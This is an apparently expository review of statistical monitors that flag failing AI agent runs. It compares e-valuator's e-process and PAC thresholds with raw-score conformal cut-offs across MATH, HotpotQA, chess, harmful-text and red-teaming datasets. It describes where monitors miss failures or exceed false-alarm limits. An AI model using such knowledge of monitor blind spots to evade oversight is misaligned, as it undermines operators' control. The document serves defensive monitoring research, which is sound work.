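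To choose a lower threshold, the operator has to know how high the evidence rises on successful runs. De la Peña and colleagues work this out from formulas or simulations. An agent's operator has neither, but can use past successful runs instead.

The key step in fitting a threshold to data is to reduce each run to one number, its highest evidence value. A run triggers an alarm at some step exactly when this value exceeds the threshold, so checking at every step needs no separate correction. The highest value also reflects the run's own length, so the operator doesn't have to choose a horizon. However, the guarantee applies only to new runs that resemble those used to fit the threshold, including in length.

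Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, set the threshold by rank. They sort the highest evidence values of $n$ runs for which the null hypothesis is true, and choose the value in position

$$k = \lceil (1 - \alpha)(n + 1) \rceil,$$

counting from the lowest. With 100 successful runs and $\alpha = 5\%$, this is position 96, so four of the 100 runs went higher. If a new successful run is interchangeable with the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. It triggers an alarm only from one of the top five, which has a probability of $5/101$, or just under 5%. The argument never uses the fact that the evidence is an e-process.

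Ding and colleagues also allow the threshold to vary from step to step, following a pattern fixed in advance. This could require more evidence at early steps, when verifier scores may be less informative. But one value that is too low can raise the threshold everywhere. Suppose the pattern is 0.1 at step one and 1 at step two, and the evidence stays at 1 at both steps. To avoid false alarms at step one, the method must multiply the whole pattern by 10, which also raises the threshold at step two to 10. Ding and colleagues recommend a constant threshold unless there is a specific reason to vary it.

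This method needs only 19 successful runs for a 5% limit, and with 19 the threshold is the highest evidence value among them. But the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, while the operator has only one set and will use its threshold for every later run. With 19 runs, 38% of calibration sets give a monitor whose actual false alarm rate is above 5%, and 14% give one above 10%.

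### The PAC threshold

A PAC threshold, short for "probably approximately correct", limits the chance of drawing a bad calibration set. The next table shows the options with 100 successful calibration runs and a 5% limit, assuming that no two runs have the same highest evidence:

| Calibration runs above the threshold | Average false alarm rate | Calibration sets that give a rate above 5% |
|---|---|---|
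| 5 | 5.9% | 62% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 44% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 12% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 4% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.6% |

Setting the threshold so that exactly 5% of the calibration runs exceed it fails more often than not. The method of Ding and colleagues lets four runs exceed it. An operator who accepts at most a 10% chance of a bad calibration set can allow only one.

E-valuator sets its threshold from the second half of the calibration set:

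1. For each of the $n$ successful runs in that half, compute the highest evidence, $M^{(i)} = \max_t \hat M_t^{(i)}$.
2. Sort these values so that $M_{(1)} \le M_{(2)} \le \cdots \le M_{(n)}$.
3. Find the lowest position $k$ that satisfies

$$P(\text{Bin}(n, 1 - \alpha) \ge k) \le \delta,$$

where $\text{Bin}(n, 1 - \alpha)$ is the number of successes in $n$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $1 - \alpha$.

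4. Flag a new run as soon as its evidence exceeds $c = M_{(k)}$.

The two halves must be separate. A classifier usually fits the runs it was trained on better than new ones, so the evidence against the successful runs among them would be too low, and so would the threshold. (Failed runs help to train the classifier but play no part in setting the threshold.)

#### Why the guarantee holds

With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, the monitor's false alarm rate is at most $\alpha$. This guarantee assumes that the successful runs used to set the threshold and the new successful runs are independent draws from the same distribution.

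Let $q$ be the $(1 - \alpha)$-quantile of the highest evidence on successful runs, which is the lowest value that at most a share $\alpha$ of these runs exceed. The false alarm rate can be above $\alpha$ only if $c < q$, which requires at least $k$ of the $n$ calibration values to lie below $q$.

By the definition of $q$, each value lies below $q$ with probability at most $1 - \alpha$. The probability that at least $k$ of the $n$ values lie below $q$ is therefore at most $P(\text{Bin}(n, 1 - \alpha) \ge k)$, which is at most $\delta$ by the choice of $k$ in step 3.

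The proof covers alarms raised when the evidence exceeds $c$, but not those raised when it equals $c$. The difference matters for LLM judges because their coarse scores produce many ties. In the three-step example with a limit of 20%, the quantile is 2.5. Only 10.4% of successful runs exceed 2.5, but 23.2% reach it. The December 2025 version of e-valuator raised the alarm when the evidence reached the threshold, and the revision corrected this.

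#### How many successful runs it takes

The strictest threshold that the calibration set can supply is the highest evidence among its successful runs. It satisfies the condition in step 3 if $(1 - \alpha)^n \le \delta$, so the operator needs

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1 - \alpha)}.$$

With fewer successful runs, e-valuator sets the threshold to infinity, which is safe but catches nothing. (The appendix of the revised paper gives this advice with the inequality reversed.)

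Sadhuka and colleagues divide the target between the two parameters. They run the procedure with a stricter limit $\alpha'$ of 0.9 times the target and a $\delta$ of 0.1 times the target. The false alarm rate is then at most $\alpha'$ except in a share $\delta$ of calibration sets, so its average over calibration sets is at most $\alpha' + \delta$, which equals the target. The last column below assumes that 60% of runs succeed and that half of them go towards the threshold:

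| Target | $\alpha'$ | $\delta$ | Successful runs needed for the threshold | Labelled runs needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 1% | 49 | about 164 |
| 5% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 116 | about 387 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 765 | about 2,550 |

A few hundred labelled runs are therefore enough for a 5% target but not for a 1% target. A weaker agent requires more labelled runs, about 1,160 for a 5% target if only 20% of its runs succeed.

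A monitor that just meets these minimum numbers leaves much of its false alarm allowance unused. With 116 successful runs and a 5% target, no calibration run may exceed the threshold, and the average false alarm rate is only about 0.9%. With 300 runs, four may exceed it, but the average is still only 1.7%. This loss comes from uncertainty about the quantile, so more labelled runs would reduce it, but they would not reduce the slack in the universal threshold.

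### Risk-controlled thresholds on the raw score

The same calibration works on the verifier's own score. Schirmer and colleagues flag a run at the first step where the score falls below a cut-off $\lambda$. This rule flags a run exactly when its lowest score is below $\lambda$, so the calibration uses each run's lowest score instead of its highest evidence. Let $\hat R(\lambda)$ be the share of the $n$ successful calibration runs that the cut-off would flag.

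**Conformal risk control** bounds the false alarm rate on average over calibration sets. It uses the cut-off

$$\hat\lambda_{\text{CRC}} = \max\left\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\}.$$

The extra $1/(n+1)$ counts the new run as if it were a false alarm. With 100 successful runs and $\alpha = 5\%$, the condition allows the cut-off to flag at most four of them, the same number as the method of Ding and colleagues. For false alarms, the two methods apply the same rank calculation to different statistics. Conformal risk control is more general because it also handles losses other than a yes-or-no error, as long as they are bounded and never decrease as $\lambda$ increases. For example, an operator could use it to limit the average share of work that false alarms destroy.

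**Upper-confidence-bound control** bounds the false alarm rate with high probability. For every possible cut-off, it computes an upper limit $U(\lambda, n, \delta)$ that is at least as high as the true false alarm rate with probability $1 - \delta$. It then uses the highest cut-off whose limit is acceptable:

$$\hat\lambda_{\text{UCB}} = \max\{\lambda : U(\lambda, n, \delta) \le \alpha\}.$$

Trying many cut-offs does not require a correction such as Bonferroni's, because neither the false alarm rate nor the limit falls as $\lambda$ rises. If the method picks a cut-off with a rate above $\alpha$, the limit must also have been too low at the lowest candidate cut-off with a rate above $\alpha$. That lowest cut-off is fixed, so the probability of this error is at most $\delta$.

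Schirmer and colleagues compute the limit with the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which works for any loss between 0 and 1. Because a false alarm either happens or does not, the exact binomial calculation also applies, and it is never looser. With 300 successful runs and e-valuator's settings for a 5% target, four runs can exceed the threshold under the binomial calculation and three under the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound. Upper-confidence-bound control with the binomial calculation is the PAC threshold applied to the raw score.

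The four methods therefore differ in only two ways:

| Statistic | Bound on average over calibration sets | Bound with probability at least $1 - \delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Ding and colleagues | PAC threshold |
| Raw score | Conformal risk control | Upper-confidence-bound control |

### What the likelihood ratio still contributes

The proof of the PAC guarantee uses only the ranks of the highest values, so it works for any statistic computed from the scores so far. The statistic need not be an e-process, a good estimate of the likelihood ratio, or even related to failure. Even random numbers would give a valid monitor, although its power would be no better than its false alarm rate. In the revised version of their paper, Sadhuka and colleagues state the result in this general form and add the PAC threshold on the raw score as a baseline.

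The link to a simple cut-off is even closer than this suggests. E-valuator's evidence is the classifier's odds of failure times a constant, $w = \hat\pi_1/(1 - \hat\pi_1)$. The alarm condition $\hat M_t > c$ is therefore equivalent to

$$\hat g_t(S_1, \ldots, S_t) < \frac{w}{w + c},$$

where $\hat g_t$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability of success. The right-hand side is a fixed number. With a PAC threshold, e-valuator is thus a cut-off on a new score, which a classifier computes from all the verifier's scores so far. The base rate $\hat\pi_1$ has no effect on the alarms: a different value would multiply the evidence and the threshold by the same factor. With the universal threshold, an error in the base rate would directly change which runs the monitor flags.

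In the revised e-valuator, the guarantee therefore comes entirely from the calibration set, and the likelihood ratio affects only the power. The ratio can still improve power because the classifier also uses the earlier scores and can treat a low score at step two differently from one at step ten. But the classifier requires half of the labelled runs, which could otherwise be used to set a raw-score threshold with less uncertainty. Experiments are needed to determine whether the better score justifies this use of the data.

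The December 2025 version relied more heavily on e-processes. Its algorithm raised the alarm at $1/\alpha$, and its first proposition used Ville's inequality to prove the guarantee for exact likelihood ratios. In the revision, the first proposition is the PAC guarantee. The December experiments had two main variants, the $1/\alpha$ threshold and the PAC threshold. Sadhuka and colleagues generally recommended the PAC threshold, but suggested that $1/\alpha$ might be better for agents that can run for arbitrarily many steps.

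The universal threshold's bound covers runs of any length, but it is proven only when the ratios are exact. Switching to a threshold fitted to data therefore gives up no proven guarantee when the ratios are estimated. The fitted threshold's PAC guarantee does not cover an agent that runs for much longer than the calibration runs.

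## Experiments comparing the e-process with heuristic thresholds

A fitted threshold gives a valid monitor for any score, so the likelihood ratio is worth using only if it catches more failures or catches them sooner. Sadhuka and colleagues tested this on six datasets. On HotpotQA, whose questions require looking up several facts, e-valuator caught 78% of failed runs at a false alarm limit of 40%, while a threshold fitted the same way to the verifier's raw score caught 36%. However, the detailed figures are for lenient false alarm limits, and on mathematics problems the monitor saved little computation relative to the number of correct answers it lost.

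### Agents, verifiers and datasets

Two of the three agents, Aviary and OctoTools, solve problems by calling tools such as a search engine. The third is Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned through each problem in steps. The table shows which verifier scored each agent (the reward model is Math-Shepherd), with its AUC and expected calibration error (ECE) averaged over all steps:

| Dataset | Task | Agent | Verifier | AUC | ECE |
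|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | OctoTools | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.700 | 0.021 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Claude Sonnet 4 | Reward model | 0.692 | 0.184 |
| HotpotQA | Questions needing several facts | Aviary | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.654 | 0.137 |
| AIME | Harder competition mathematics | Claude Sonnet 4 | Reward model | 0.624 | 0.083 |
| GSM8k | School word problems | Aviary | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.602 | 0.053 |
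| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | Claude Sonnet 4 | Reward model | 0.592 | 0.086 |

All of these verifiers are weak, which probably makes e-valuator look better relative to a simple cut-off than it would with a strong verifier, because the two methods coincide when the score reflects the whole history. Both Claude models are also several generations old, and the runs on MedQA and HotpotQA average fewer than five steps, whereas coding agents often take dozens.

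For each dataset, Sadhuka and colleagues calibrated on 20% of the runs and tested on the other 80%, and repeated this with 50 random splits. The spread across splits shows how much the results depend on the choice of calibration runs, but not how they would change with a new agent or new tasks, because every split draws on the same runs.

The revised paper compares e-valuator with four baselines. Two use a cut-off at $\alpha$, one on the raw verifier score and the other on the isotonically recalibrated score. The third uses a PAC threshold on the raw score. The fourth, randomized Ville, uses the universal threshold with a random check at the last step.

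### Detection on HotpotQA

In these runs, the agent could search for a page, look up a term in it, or submit an answer. With a false alarm limit of 40%, the revised paper reports:

| Method | Statistic | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier | Raw score | 60% | 84% | 24 points |
| PAC threshold on the raw score | Raw score | 12% | 36% | 24 points |
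| Randomized Ville | Evidence | 41% | 84% | 43 points |
| E-valuator | Evidence | 31% | 78% | 47 points |

A monitor that flagged runs at random would flag both groups equally often, so the last column shows how far each method improves on chance. The methods that use the evidence do about twice as well as those that use the raw score. The choice of threshold affects this column much less and mainly determines how many runs the monitor flags.

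The gap between 78% and 36% overstates the benefit, because e-valuator also raised more false alarms. An operator could match its false alarm rate of 31% by choosing at random between the two raw-score cut-offs for each run, in the right proportions. This would catch 55% of the failures, 23 percentage points fewer than e-valuator caught, although a cut-off between those two might close some of the gap.

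The improvement could come from using the earlier scores, from treating the same score differently at different steps, or from counting run length as evidence. The experiments do not separate these effects, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the verifier's scores and how much from run length.

The raw-score PAC threshold flagged only 12% of successful runs, far below the 40% limit, probably because of tied scores. If many successful runs share the lowest score, a cut-off must flag all of them or none, and flagging all of them may exceed the limit. Evidence computed from several scores has fewer ties, so e-valuator can set its threshold more finely. This practical advantage does not come from using an e-process, and a judge with more finely graded scores would reduce it.

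Huang and colleagues found a more severe version of the same problem with a different monitor, which sorts runs into a limited number of risk states. They trained 48 versions of it on four benchmarks and set each threshold for a false alarm rate of 10%. Twenty-five of the versions never raised an alarm on any test run, because successful calibration runs had reached the highest-risk state so often that every threshold permitted by the 10% limit excluded that state.

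Even e-valuator's result on HotpotQA would be hard to use in practice. Stopping every flagged run would lose 31% of the correct answers. If 60 of 100 runs succeed, the monitor flags about 19 successes and 31 failures, so 37% of its alarms are false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second check.

According to Sadhuka and colleagues' abstract in the ICML 2026 listing, e-valuator has greater power and better false alarm control than other strategies. On HotpotQA, the raw verifier and randomized Ville had higher power, but both exceeded the false alarm limit, randomized Ville by only one percentage point. The claim about power therefore applies only to methods that stay within the limit. The December 2025 version reports that e-valuator with a PAC threshold had the highest power of these methods for every dataset and every $\alpha$ tested. However, that version's baselines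 did not include the closest competitor, a fitted threshold on the raw score.

The December results also show that a raw cut-off's false alarm rate is hard to predict. The rate stayed below the target on MATH and MedQA, but exceeded it on HotpotQA for targets above 40%. An operator could not have foreseen this from the verifier's calibration error, which was larger on MATH than on HotpotQA. Even after calibration with isotonic regression, the verifier flagged 61% of successful runs and 84% of failed ones on HotpotQA at a target of 50%, compared with 48% and 81% for e-valuator with a PAC threshold.

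### Earlier alarms and token savings

On MATH, with a false alarm limit of 30%, e-valuator took an average of 5.5 steps to detect a failure, while every baseline took at least 6.8. The methods' actual false alarm rates could still differ under this limit, and a monitor that flags more runs also tends to flag them sooner.

Example runs in the December version show that many MATH alarms came right after the first step. At that point there is no earlier evidence to combine, so any advantage over a raw cut-off must come from using a separate classifier for each step.

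Sadhuka and colleagues take the early alarms as a sign that the agent's first action greatly affects success. But the first score may instead mainly reflect how hard the problem is. In that case, a model that reads only the question could predict many of the failures before the agent starts, and save even more computation.

The e-valuator experiments measured token savings by stopping every flagged run and counting it as a wrong answer. In the revised paper, e-valuator used 84% of the original tokens on MATH, and accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. This is barely better than skipping 16% of the problems at random, which would also save about 16% of the tokens and leave accuracy at about 48%.

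The cost formula of Liang and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. The monitor saved 16% of the tokens but lost 14% of the correct answers (8 of every 57). Tokens per solved problem therefore fell to $0.84/0.86 \approx 0.98$ of their previous level, before counting the cost of running the reward model. If the reward model costs more than about 2% as much to run as the agent, the monitor makes each solved problem more expensive. An operator who needs as many correct answers as possible would be better off without the monitor.

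Other results are somewhat better:

| Experiment | Tokens used | Share of original accuracy kept | Tokens per correct answer, relative to no monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, revised version | 84% | 86% | 0.98 |
| MATH, December version | 81% | 86% | 0.94 |
| Best result reported | 80% | 90% | 0.89 |
| Skipping 20% of problems at random | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |

In the December experiment on MATH, the raw and calibrated verifiers needed more than 95% of the tokens to keep 86% of the accuracy. Random skipping would need only 86% of the tokens, so stopping runs with these verifiers was worse than ignoring the scores. Their alarms came late, after most of the tokens had been used, but each false alarm still lost a whole answer. On MMLU-Pro, e-valuator reached 50% accuracy with 233,324 tokens, while the raw and calibrated verifiers needed more than 250,000.

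Longer tasks may offer larger savings. *BAGEN* stopped a run when the agent predicted that it would fail, and the savings were largest on warehouse tasks and software issues. Savings were close to zero on a search benchmark because its runs usually ended before the agent predicted failure. The short question-answering runs in the e-valuator experiments are more like those in the search benchmark.

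A monitor also helps less when the agent succeeds more often, because there is less wasted work to avoid and the same false alarm rate loses more correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 57% of the MATH problems in these experiments, whereas Schirmer and colleagues report 90% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A monitor that wrongly stops 14% of successful runs would lose 8 correct answers per 100 problems at a 57% success rate, but almost 13 at 90%.

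After an alarm, the operator could use the saved tokens to restart the run, which might recover some of the lost answers. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest this as future work but warn that some restart strategies may violate the method's assumptions.

### The universal threshold on short and long runs

The December version tested the universal threshold more thoroughly. With $\alpha = 50\%$, the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the evidence reaches 2:

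| Dataset | Average steps | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 2.4 | 4.5% |
| HotpotQA | 4.7 | 21% |

The longer runs waste less of the permitted 50%, as Sadhuka and colleagues expected. This only weakly supports their expectation, because the datasets also differ in their agents and questions.

On HotpotQA, the universal threshold caught 62% of the failures and flagged 21% of the successful runs, while the PAC threshold caught 81% and flagged 48%. The gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate is therefore larger for the universal threshold, at 41 points compared with 33. An operator who finds a 48% false alarm rate too high might well prefer the universal threshold here, or a PAC threshold with a stricter target.

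A Bonferroni version of the test also stayed within every limit but was even more conservative, as expected. The revision no longer uses this baseline.

#### Chess games

To test longer sequences, Sadhuka and colleagues used games between human players on the website Lichess, which often last more than 50 moves. The null hypothesis was that White would win, and a draw counted as a failure. The verifier was Stockfish, a chess program that rates each position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A published formula converts its rating $s$ into a probability:

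$$P(\text{White wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,s}}.$$

An advantage of one pawn ($s = 100$) gives White a 59% chance of winning. A level position gives 50%, which leaves no probability for a draw.

The evidence barely separated the two groups after the first move, but the gap widened as the games went on. With so many moves, the universal threshold performed about as well as the PAC threshold. At low values of $\alpha$, however, its false alarm rate exceeded the limit, and the raw and calibrated verifiers exceeded it by more.

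Sadhuka and colleagues attribute the violations to errors in the estimated ratios for long games. This is plausible because the classifier for move 50 has to fit 50 weights using only the games that lasted that long.

The result weakens their suggestion that the universal threshold might suit agents that can run for arbitrarily many steps. Long runs reduce the allowance it wastes, but they also make the ratio harder to estimate. An operator who wants a strict limit on a long-running agent therefore cannot rely on $1/\alpha$ without checking it on labelled runs. (The revision replaces chess with AIME, so its six datasets no longer include games of this length.)

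### Calibration size and choice of classifier

Sadhuka and colleagues varied the amount of calibration data on MATH, for which they had 5,000 runs. Above a few hundred labelled runs, more data made little difference to power or false alarms. With only 50 labelled runs, the December version sometimes exceeded its false-alarm limit.

The revision avoids this failure by raising no alarms when there are too few successful runs. Under the default settings in Sadhuka and colleagues' software documentation, the monitor cannot raise an alarm at a limit of 25% or below with 50 labelled runs and a success rate of 57%. With 100 labelled runs, it cannot raise one at 15% or below.

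These minimums matter for interpreting the experiments because only 20% of each dataset was available for calibration. If the agent succeeds 57% of the time, a dataset needs about 2,000 runs before e-valuator can raise any alarm at a 5% limit on false alarms. MATH is large enough, but on a smaller dataset e-valuator would satisfy the limit only because it could not raise an alarm.

The support vector machine, which gave nearly the same results as logistic regression, was also tried only on MATH. MATH is an easy test of the estimator because many of the alarms there come after the first step, when the classifier has only one score and most methods will rank the runs in nearly the same order. The choice of classifier could matter much more in a setting like chess, where the ratio depends on dozens of scores.

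### What is known about limits of 5% and 10%

An operator who stops runs automatically will usually want to limit the false alarm rate to well below 30%. Both versions of the paper show results for stricter limits only in plots, and the detailed figures in the text are for limits of 30% to 50%. It is hard to estimate performance at stricter limits from those figures. On HotpotQA, e-valuator caught 78% of failures with a false alarm rate of 31%. Acting on a random 16% of the alarms would reduce that rate to 5% and catch about 13% of the failures. A properly chosen threshold should catch more than that, but the share could be anywhere between 13% and 78%.

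The PAC threshold also wastes more of its allowance at strict limits. In the MATH experiment, 1,000 runs were available for calibration, so about 285 successful ones could be used to set the threshold. If no two runs have the same highest evidence, the binomial rule gives these averages:

| False alarm limit | Calibration successes allowed above the threshold | Average false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
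| 30% | 62 of 285 | 22% |
| 10% | 14 of 285 | 5.2% |
| 5% | 4 of 285 | 1.7% |

When the false-alarm limit is 30%, the monitor's actual false-alarm rate is almost three quarters of the limit, but when the limit is 5%, the rate is only about a third of it. The power at 5% is therefore that of a monitor that flags fewer than one in fifty successful runs.

The universal threshold can be set without calibration successes, but it is least reliable in this range. It exceeded strict limits on chess. In an independent test on MATH, Schirmer and colleagues found that it exceeded both the 5% and 10% limits for one of two models.

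Results from other monitors suggest that power at a 10% limit on false alarms varies widely between tasks. On tau2-bench, one version of the monitor that Huang and colleagues trained caught 83.7% of failed runs and flagged 8.8% of successful ones. No version caught more than 24.7% of failed runs on SkillsBench or 31.3% on TerminalBench.

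## Whether a simple threshold with a guarantee does as well

On HotpotQA, e-valuator caught more than twice as many failures as a fitted cut-off on the verifier's raw score. But when Schirmer and colleagues compared the two approaches on other data in July 2026, a single cut-off on the raw score caught about as many failures and raised alarms earlier. The results conflict even on MATH, which both groups used.

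The most plausible explanation is that the verifiers' scores meant different things. A simple cut-off works well if one bad score is enough to show that a run has failed, but combining scores works better if each bad score is only weak evidence. No study has tested this explanation directly, but results from other kinds of monitors are broadly consistent with it.

### Four monitors on the same scores

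Schirmer and colleagues compared four monitors using the same verifier scores and the same calibration set. Two apply a single cut-off to the raw score at every step, which is set by conformal risk control in one and by upper-confidence-bound control in the other. The other two are e-valuator with the universal threshold and e-valuator with the PAC threshold. The fairest comparison is between upper-confidence-bound control and the PAC threshold, because both bound the false alarm rate with high probability and not just on average.

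On MATH, the agents were Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. OpenAI's o3-mini produced the labels by comparing each final answer with the reference solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, scored every step.

The other two tests looked for harmful text instead of wrong answers. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li et al. (2025) built FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompts and responses with labels for individual tokens, and trained a small language model on it to score a response after every token. The model classified responses with a macro F1 score (a measure of accuracy) above 0.95 after reading only the first 18% of the tokens on average. Schirmer and colleagues used this model as the verifier in one test. The dataset for the other test contains conversations in which people tried to make a language model misbehave, with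 a rating of how well each attack worked. The verifier for that test was Llama Guard, a general safety classifier not trained specifically on this data, which scored the conversation after every turn.

| Dataset | Verifier | Higher power | Earlier alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Qwen reward model | About level | Simple cut-offs |
| FineHarm | Classifier trained on this dataset | Simple cut-offs | Simple cut-offs |
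| Red-teaming conversations | Llama Guard | E-valuator with PAC threshold | Simple cut-offs |

On MATH, the simple thresholds flagged failures about halfway through the solution, much earlier than e-valuator did. Power was close to 1 on FineHarm but stayed below 0.8 on the red-teaming conversations. Schirmer and colleagues conclude that the quality of the verifier limits how well a monitor can perform.

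False alarm rates stayed within their limits except on Mistral's solutions, where e-valuator with the universal threshold exceeded the 5% and 10% limits. This method also had the highest power on MATH at strict limits, but on Mistral it achieved that power by exceeding them. Mistral's low success rate may have contributed to the excess false alarms, because the classifiers had few successful runs to learn from, and misjudging how successful runs score can make the bets unfair.

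### Opposite results on MATH

Sadhuka and colleagues found that a PAC threshold on the raw score had less power than e-valuator on MATH, as well as on HotpotQA and MedQA. It was also slow. To keep the accuracy that e-valuator kept with 84% of the tokens, it needed more than 98% of them. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Sadhuka and colleagues | Schirmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
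| Agent and share of problems solved | Claude Sonnet 4 (57%) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (90%), Mistral-7B (26%) |
| Verifier | Math-Shepherd reward model | Qwen reward model |
| Calculation behind the raw-score cut-off | Exact binomial | Hoeffding–Bentkus bound |
| Power of the raw-score cut-off | Lower than e-valuator | About level |
| Its alarms | Later than e-valuator | Earlier |

The choice of bound can't explain the conflict. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound is always at least as conservative as the binomial one, so it put the raw-score cut-off at a slight disadvantage in the study where that cut-off did well.

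Tied scores are a good explanation for why the raw-score cut-off did worse on HotpotQA, where Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote its probabilities as text. They don't explain why it also did worse on MATH, where Sadhuka and colleagues computed the score from the reward model's output probabilities, which vary almost continuously.

The labels may also differ. Claude Sonnet 4 solved surprisingly few problems, only 57%, from a dataset on which the smaller Haiku 4.5 solved 90%. A stricter check of the final answers may explain part of the gap. If so, some of the "failures" in the e-valuator experiment were correct solutions, which a verifier of mathematical reasoning shouldn't be expected to flag. This is a guess, and it wouldn't by itself explain why e-valuator did better than the raw score.

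#### The strength of the verifier

E-valuator adds less when the verifier is better, and with an ideal score it is a simple cut-off. Math-Shepherd's scores had an AUC of only 0.692 on MATH, whereas with the Qwen reward model all four monitors caught more than 90% of Mistral's failures at a false alarm limit of about 30%. The results on harmful text fit this pattern, since e-valuator was ahead with Llama Guard and behind with the specialised classifier.

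However, e-valuator does not always help when the verifier is weak, because combining scores cannot recover information that the scores lack. Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the reward model with Mistral's own token probabilities, scoring each step by the probability of its least likely token. This takes almost no extra compute because the agent computes these probabilities anyway. At the same limit of about 30%, power fell from more than 90% to around 50%, and e-valuator's power also fell by a large amount.

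#### One fatal score or many weak ones

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the paper behind the Qwen reward model, distinguishes two kinds of step score. The first is the probability that a step is correct. The lowest such score is a reasonable summary of a whole solution, because one wrong step can spoil the answer. The second is an estimate of the chance of reaching the right answer from that step, which a model learns from sampled completions. This estimate already reflects all the steps so far, so a low value from an earlier step may be out of date. For models that give the second kind of score, the last score worked significantly better than the lowest score or the product of all scores for picking the best of several finished solutions.

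A constant cut-off flags a run whenever its lowest score falls below the cut-off, so it should suit the first kind better. Math-Shepherd is of the second kind, and the Qwen model is probably closer to the first. That would explain why the same rule did well in the study that used the Qwen model and badly in the one that used Math-Shepherd.

E-valuator has the opposite weakness, at least with logistic regression, which sums weighted scores. Suppose a failed solution has nine steps that score 0.95 and one that scores 0.05, while a successful solution scores 0.85 at all ten steps. The totals are 8.6 and 8.5, so a sum with equal weights rates the failure slightly better than the success. Unequal weights help little if the error can occur at any step. The lowest scores, 0.05 and 0.85, separate the two runs easily. The sum does better when the verifier is noisy, because successful runs then also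 get an occasional very low score, which affects the sum less than the minimum.

A more flexible classifier could learn to react to a single low score. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a support vector machine did not help on MATH, but they tested it with Math-Shepherd, where a single low score probably means less.

#### Scores that change during the run

Schirmer and colleagues note as a second limitation that their method ignores any trend in the scores across steps. Suppose successful runs typically score 0.5 at step one and 0.9 at step five, while failed runs score 0.4 and 0.6. A constant cut-off must stay below 0.5 to avoid flagging successful runs at step one, so it misses a score of 0.6 at step five, even though that score suggests failure by then. E-valuator can handle this because it trains a separate classifier for every step.

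This advantage doesn't require combining scores, and many of e-valuator's alarms on MATH came after a single score. A cut-off that varies from step to step might therefore provide much of e-valuator's advantage there. Schirmer and colleagues suggest such a method as future work, but neither study included one.

#### The data that the classifiers need

E-valuator trains its classifiers on half of the calibration runs, and that half must include enough failures as well as successes. With 1,000 calibration runs, an agent that solves 57% of its tasks provides about 215 failures for training, and one that solves 90% provides about 50.

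FineHarm is harder still for e-valuator. The verifier scores every token, so a response of 200 tokens requires 200 classifiers, and the last of them has 200 inputs. Poor estimates at late steps can also delay alarms at early ones, because the PAC threshold depends on the highest evidence that successful runs reach at any step. A few estimates that are far too high near the end raise the threshold for the whole run. This could be one reason for e-valuator's late alarms, although neither study examined it.

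### Are the simple cut-off's alarms really earlier?

The delay that Schirmer and colleagues report leaves out missed failures, which can make a better monitor look slower. Suppose there are 100 failed runs of 20 steps each. Monitor A catches 50 of them, all at step 8. Monitor B catches the same 50 at step 8 and another 30 at step 16.

| | Failures caught | Average delay of caught failures | Steps run on all 100 failures |
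|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 50 | 0.40 | 1,400 |
| Monitor B | 80 | 0.55 | 1,280 |

Monitor B is never later than monitor A and saves more computation, but its average delay is longer.

This effect may explain part of the difference on the red-teaming conversations, where e-valuator with the PAC threshold caught more failures. It can't explain the difference on FineHarm, where the simple cut-offs caught more failures and still had the shorter delay. On MATH, the two methods' power was too similar for the effect to matter much. If e-valuator caught 85 failures instead of 80, and caught the extra five only at the last step, its average delay would rise from 0.50 to 0.53. The simple cut-off was therefore faster on MATH, unless the two methods caught largely different failures.

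Sadhuka and colleagues report the average number of steps until a failed run triggers an alarm. On HotpotQA, with a limit of 40%, this was 3.2 steps for e-valuator and 4.3 for the PAC threshold on the raw score. They do not specify how undetected failures count. If these count at their full length, missing more failures raises the average. The PAC threshold missed 64% of the failures, so much of the gap could come from missed failures instead of slow alarms. In that case, each group used a measure that tends to favour the method it recommends. It would be fairer to compare the number of steps run on all failures, at equal false alarm rates.

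### Evidence from reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and much of it is often unnecessary. Deciding when to cut it short is like monitoring an agent, because stopping early saves computation but can lose a correct answer.

*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) compares a learned stopping rule with an even simpler baseline, which gives every question the same number of tokens. The learned rule interrupts the model at up to 14 points and asks for a provisional answer. A logistic regression then combines eight features, including the model's confidence in the answer, how long the answer has stayed the same and the number of tokens used. Both methods had to ensure, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of all questions were "lost", meaning that the model would have answered them correctly with full reasoning but did not with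 shortened reasoning.

Neither method was consistently better. Across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the learned rule saved an average of 22.7% of the tokens and the fixed budget saved 20.5%. The learned rule saved 10.4 to 17.0 percentage points more on open-ended mathematics problems with two Qwen3 models, while the fixed budget saved 4.4 to 14.3 points more on MMLU-Pro. In 8 of the 15 combinations, the better method changed at least once as the permitted risk rose from 5% to 20%. A comparison of agent monitors at a 40% limit may therefore be a poor guide to which is better at 5%.

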